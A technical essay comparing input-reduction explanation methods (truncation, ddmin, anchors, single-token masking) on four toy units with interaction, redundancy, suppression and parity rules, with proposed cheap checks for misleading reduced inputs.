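
Each of the four units below reads seven context tokens, t1 to t7, and then a pivot, which stays in every reduced text. A unit either fires or does not fire. Removing a token leaves a gap, so the other tokens keep their positions. The gap has no effect of its own. All four units fire on the full text.

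| Unit | Rule | A similar case in language |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Fires if t1 and t6 are both present | "New" and "York" |
| Redundancy | Fires if t2 or t6 is present | "Paris" or "the Eiffel Tower" |
| Suppression | Silent only if t5 is present and t3 is absent | The "bank" neuron, which "river" silences unless "loan" is also there |
| Parity | Fires if the number of context tokens is odd | An open quotation, which follows an odd number of quotation marks |

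Seven tokens give 2⁷ = 128 possible contexts, including the pivot alone and the full text. The interaction unit fires on 32 of them, the redundancy and suppression units on 96 each, and the parity unit on 64.

### Truncation and ddmin

Hildebrandt and Zeller require only that ddmin's chunks be about equal in size, so seven tokens can split into three and four or into four and three. Here the smaller chunk comes first. The table lists the contexts each method tests, in order and without repeats. Digits stand for tokens, and bold means the unit fired.

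| Unit | Truncation | ddmin |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | none, 7, 67, 567, 4567, 34567, 234567, **1234567** | 123, 4567, 1, 23, 45, 67, 234567, **14567**, **167**, 6, 7, 17, **16** |
| Redundancy | none, 7, **67** | **123**, 1, **23**, **2** |
| Suppression | **none** | **123**, **1** |
| Parity | none, **7** | **123**, **1** |

For the interaction unit, truncation has to reach back to t1, so it keeps all seven tokens. Masking them one at a time, as Foote and colleagues do, then shows that only t1 and t6 matter. ddmin reduces the input directly to {t1, t6}. Both methods take 13 runs of the model, not counting the run on the full text. Either result identifies the right tokens and, since neither token is enough alone, also shows that they work together.

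For the redundancy unit, truncation stops as soon as it reaches t6, and masking then discards t7, leaving t6. ddmin returns t2, because t2 is in the first chunk it tests. Each answer is correct but gives only half of the rule. Masking single tokens in the full text finds neither, because when one is masked, the other still activates the unit.

The suppression unit fires on the pivot alone, so truncation stops before adding any context. The unit therefore violates ddmin's requirement that the empty context must not trigger the response. A plain run of ddmin never tests the empty context and ends on t1, a token that has no effect on the unit. The result is not even 1-minimal, since the unit still fires when t1 is removed. QuickXplain, as Rodler presents it, avoids this mistake if the pivot is the background, because it first tests the pivot alone and returns the empty set.

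For the parity unit, truncation returns t7 and ddmin returns t1. Both are subset-minimal, because each consists of one token and the unit is silent on the pivot alone. The difference comes from the search, not the tokens. If ddmin's first chunk had contained four tokens instead of three, the unit would have been silent on it, and ddmin would also have returned t7.

ddmin runs exactly the same tests on the suppression and parity units and gets the same results. It would also do so for a unit that really does detect t1. Nothing in the record of the search can tell these three rules apart, so any evidence that separates them has to come from further runs.

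### Anchors

For anchors, each token outside the fixed set stays with probability 1/2, independently of the others. This is close to how the standard program works. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) shows that the program's default setting for text amounts to replacing each word outside the anchor with a fixed marker half the time. The original anchors paper instead describes swapping in similar words.

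There are few enough tokens to calculate every candidate's precision exactly. Precision is how often the unit fires across the contexts that contain the candidate's fixed tokens.

| Unit | Nothing fixed | One token fixed | Shortest set with precision of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.25 | 0.5 for t1 or t6, 0.25 for others | {t1, t6}, precision 1 |
| Redundancy | 0.75 | 1 for t2 or t6, 0.75 for others | {t2} or {t6}, precision 1 |
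| Suppression | 0.75 | 1 for t3, 0.5 for t5, 0.75 for others | {t3}, precision 1 |
| Parity | 0.5 | 0.5 for every token | All seven, precision 1 |

The anchor for the suppression unit is correct in that t3 guarantees firing whatever else is in the context. But it omits t5, the only token that can stop the unit from firing. Fixing t5 lowers the precision from 0.75 to 0.5 if t3 is free to vary, and makes no difference if t3 is fixed, so a shortest anchor never includes it. Letting anchors also use the absence of words, a proposal Lopardo and colleagues mention, wouldn't help here, because an anchor has to be true of the original text, which contains t5.

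They prove something similar for classifiers that add up weighted word counts. Under mild conditions, their idealized version of the search selects only words that push toward the prediction, starting with the strongest, so the anchors give no information about words that push against it.

If even one token is free, the parity unit fires in half of the possible contexts, so only the full set of tokens passes. The search may also be slow in practice, because the sampling procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues use can need a very large number of runs to separate nearly tied candidates. They suggest a larger tolerance or a limit on the number of samples.

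A unit that fires only when all seven tokens are present has the same long anchor as the parity unit. Its precision starts at 1/128 and doubles with each token fixed, whereas the parity unit's precision stays at 0.5 until the last token is fixed. An anchor can also be long because the input only just gets its prediction. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the model gives a man a 0.57 probability of a high salary, and his anchor contains nine of his 12 features. Reporting the precision at each step of the search would help a reader tell these cases apart.

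The required precision of 0.95 causes a separate error when words repeat. Lopardo and colleagues consider a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If each word occurs once, the anchor contains both. But if "very" occurs five times, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 1/2⁵, or about 0.97, so {good} alone meets the threshold. With four copies the chance is 0.94, so "very" is still needed. They ran the standard program 100 times on each version, and adding the fifth copy usually made "very" disappear from the anchor, even though the classifier's rule hadn't changed. Removing all copies of a word together, as LIME does, would avoid the problem.

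### The results side by side

The first column of results comes from masking one token at a time in the full text, which takes seven runs. The numbers in brackets show how many runs truncation and ddmin needed. Calculating the anchors' precisions exactly requires all 128 contexts.

| Unit | Masking the full text | Truncation, then masking | ddmin | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | t1 and t6 | t1 and t6 (13) | t1 and t6 (13) | t1 and t6 |
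| Redundancy | Nothing | t6 (4) | t2 (4) | t2 or t6 |
| Suppression | t3 | Pivot alone (1) | t1 (2) | t3 |
| Parity | All seven | t7 (2) | t1 (2) | All seven |

Only the interaction unit gives the same answer with every method. For the other three, a single method would usually give a short, plausible but incomplete answer, and trying a second would usually reveal a conflict. The shortest searches are the least informative here, and a reduction that ends after two runs reveals very little about the unit.

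Masking and anchors agree on every unit except the redundant one. Both keep much of the original text in place, so they mostly measure what a token does in the context of the others. Truncation and ddmin instead search for text that is sufficient with little or nothing around it.

### When being sufficient alone is enough

The interaction and redundancy units have monotone tests, so a fragment that is sufficient alone still makes them fire when other parts of the text are restored. The other two units' tests are not monotone, so restoring text can stop those units from firing.

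A subset S of the seven tokens U is sufficient alone if p(S) = 1, meaning the unit fires on the pivot with only the tokens in S. Within this text, S is sufficient in any context if p(T) = 1 for every subset T of U that contains S. Weinbauer and colleagues call this second condition deletion sufficiency.

The second condition always implies the first, because T can be S. If p is monotone, the first also implies the second, because when S passes, so does every set T that contains S. The two kinds of sufficiency are therefore equivalent for a monotone test.

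Conversely, if every set that is sufficient alone is also sufficient in any context, then whenever S passes, every T containing S passes, so the test is monotone. A single counterexample shows that a test isn't monotone. The parity unit provides one, because {t1} passes and {t1, t2} does not.

The fragments in the examples differ in this respect. Each token appears in 64 contexts. The redundancy unit fires on all 64 that contain t2, but of the 64 that contain t1, the suppression unit does not fire on 16 and the parity unit does not fire on 32.

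Zeller's 1999 paper on code changes used the stronger condition, calling a set of changes "failure-inducing" only if no larger set containing it gives a working program. The later definition for ddmin requires only that the reduced input itself still fail. This is easier to check but doesn't establish whether the input would still fail with other parts added back.

The proof covers only tokens that are in the text, so the fragment can still fail in another one, as "great" does after "not".

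### What one minimal set leaves open

For a monotone test, the full list of subset-minimal sets determines the result on every context, because a context passes exactly when it contains a set on the list. If it contains one, it passes by monotonicity. Conversely, if a context passes, tokens can be deleted until any further deletion would make it fail, and the remaining tokens form a subset-minimal set.

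One set from the list determines much less. Suppose a researcher knows that the test is monotone and that {t2} is a minimal set. Every context with t2 then passes, but the results for contexts without t2 are unknown, except that the empty context (the pivot alone) must fail. There are 7,828,354 monotone tests on the other six tokens (the Dedekind number for six elements). Only one of them passes on the empty context, which leaves 7,828,353 possible rules, such as "t2 or t6" and "t2, or t4 with t7".

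If a unit isn't monotonic, even the full list of its minimal sets isn't enough to identify its rule. The minimal sets for the parity unit are the seven single tokens, and a unit that fires on any context except the empty one has the same list. The suppression unit and a unit that always fires both have the empty set as their only minimal set.

The list can also be long. No minimal set contains another, which limits their number. Seven tokens can be added to the pivot one at a time in 7! = 5,040 orders. A given set of k tokens appears in k!(7 − k)! of these orders, because its own tokens must come first, in any order, and the rest must follow. Two minimal sets can't appear in the same order, since the earlier one would lie inside the later one. The product k!(7 − k)! is smallest when k is 3 or 4, where it is 144. Each minimal set therefore appears in at least 144 of the 5,040 orders, so there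 are at most 5,040/144 = 35 minimal sets.

The same argument gives at most 184,756 minimal sets for 20 tokens. For n tokens, the limit is the number of ways to choose half of them, rounded down if n is odd. Some tests reach this limit, including "at least K elements", which Marques-Silva and Janota give as an example of a monotone test. With K = 10 and 20 tokens, every group of ten tokens is a minimal set.

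Most components probably have far fewer minimal sets than that on any one text, but a researcher can't assume so. If only a few tokens are in question, running every combination is simpler than searching for minimal sets. It also gives the complete rule for the text, whether or not the rule is monotone. This takes 128 runs for seven tokens and 1,048,576 for 20.

### Cheap checks on a reduced input

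Each check below starts from the set that ddmin returned. Results in bold contradict the simple reading that the unit detects exactly this set.

| Check | Runs | Interaction, {t1, t6} | Redundancy, {t2} | Suppression, {t1} | Parity, {t1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pivot alone | 1 | Silent | Silent | **Fires** | Silent |
| Delete the found set from the full text | 1 | Silent | **Fires** | **Fires** | Silent |
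| Restore removed tokens at random | 11 | Always fires | Always fires | **Silent 1/4 of the time** | **Silent 1/2 of the time** |
| Repeat ddmin in reverse order | 2–15 | {t1, t6} | **{t6}** | **{t4}** | **{t7}** |
| Look for further disjoint sets | 1–7 | None | **{t6}** | **{t2}, {t3}** | None |
| Find the smallest deletion that silences the unit | 7–28 | {t1} or {t6} | **{t2, t6}** | **{t3}** | **Any one token** |

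The first three checks take a total of 13 runs, the same number ddmin needed for the interaction unit, and they reveal all three misleading results. They are a sensible minimum for anyone who reports a reduced input.

Random restoration means keeping the found set and putting each removed token back with probability 1/2. For the suppression unit, a restored context is silent if it includes t5 and leaves out t3, which happens with probability 1/4. The chance of seeing at least one silent context in 11 tries is 1 − 0.75¹¹, or about 96%. This chance depends on how many particular tokens must be restored or left out, not on the length of the text. If "loan" occurred five times in the text about the bank, a restored context would be silent only if "river" returned and all five copies of "loan" stayed out. The probability of that is 1/64, so a 95% chance of seeing it would take 191 tries. Restoring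 or removing all copies of a word together brings the probability back to 1/4.

Besides revealing a problem, a silent context can help the two delta debugging algorithms find the tokens responsible. Suppose the restored context is {t1, t2, t5, t7}. If we reverse the test, as Hildebrandt and Zeller did with the compiler options that prevented a crash, ddmin looks for a small part of this context that still silences the unit. The unit fires on {t1, t2} and is silent on {t5, t7} and then on {t5}, so ddmin identifies t5 after three runs. The dd algorithm, which Zeller uses to narrow the difference between two inputs, can then compare the silent context with the full text, which also contains t3, t4 and t6. Adding t3 to the silent context makes the unit fire, so t3 is the token that cancels the suppression. These four runs recover both parts of a rule that none of the methods in the comparison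 found.

Deleting the found set from the full text is the redundancy check that takes the least computation, but a set can pass both this check and the sufficiency test without revealing the unit's rule. For the parity unit, {t1} is sufficient alone, and the unit stops firing when t1 is deleted from the full text, so t1 is also necessary there. {t1} therefore meets the combined requirement of Wang, Wang and Wang, as would any of the other six tokens.

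The search for disjoint sets, which Carter and colleagues also use, continues from that deletion. For the redundancy unit, it finds t2 and then t6, which is the complete rule. For the suppression unit, it finds t1, t2 and t3, and then stops because the remaining context has t5 without t3. The result looks like redundancy among three tokens, but the unit ignores two of them. Testing the pivot alone first prevents this misreading and takes one extra run.

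A researcher can find the smallest silencing deletion by masking each token of the full text in turn, then masking pairs only if no single token silences the unit. Here there are seven single tokens and 21 pairs, so finding {t2, t6} for the redundancy unit takes up to 28 runs. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the single deletions would take 1,000 runs and the pairs another 499,500. For long texts, ddmin is a better way to search for a small set of deletions, though it gives only a 1-minimal set and works only if the pivot alone is silent.

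Single deletions also test monotonicity without extra computation. If ddmin returns {t1} and the unit stops firing when t2 is deleted from the full text, then {t1} passes but a larger set containing it fails, which violates monotonicity. This happens with the parity unit, and with the suppression unit when t3 is deleted.

Reversing the order takes as much computation as a second reduction, but it can find a trigger that less expensive computations miss. Suppose a fifth unit fires if t1 is present together with t6 or t7. ddmin returns {t1, t7}. The pivot alone does not make the unit fire, deleting {t1, t7} stops it from firing, and random restoration never does, because the test is monotone. The search for disjoint sets ends immediately because both triggers need t1. But ddmin in reverse order returns {t1, t6}. Single deletions also hint at a second trigger, because deleting t7 from the full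 text has no effect although t7 is in the reported set.

An anchor that changes between runs of a randomized method is likewise a sign of redundancy. Lopardo and colleagues compared anchors for a simple review classifier with the words that carried the most weight in it. On IMDB film reviews, the average overlap was 0.32, and it rose to 0.59 for reviews that the classifier labeled positive with a probability below 0.75. They explain that when a prediction is easy, many anchors are equally good and the program picks one at random.

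All of these checks rearrange the tokens of one text. Learning about tokens that this text doesn't contain requires starting again from other texts, with a full reduction each time. For the parity unit, ddmin would return a different word from nearly every text, chosen by its position, and the lack of any connection between the words would be the clue. For the suppression unit, the most useful text would mention a river and no loan. The unit doesn't fire on such a text, so a collection of texts that make it fire will never include one, and the researcher has to look for it on purpose.
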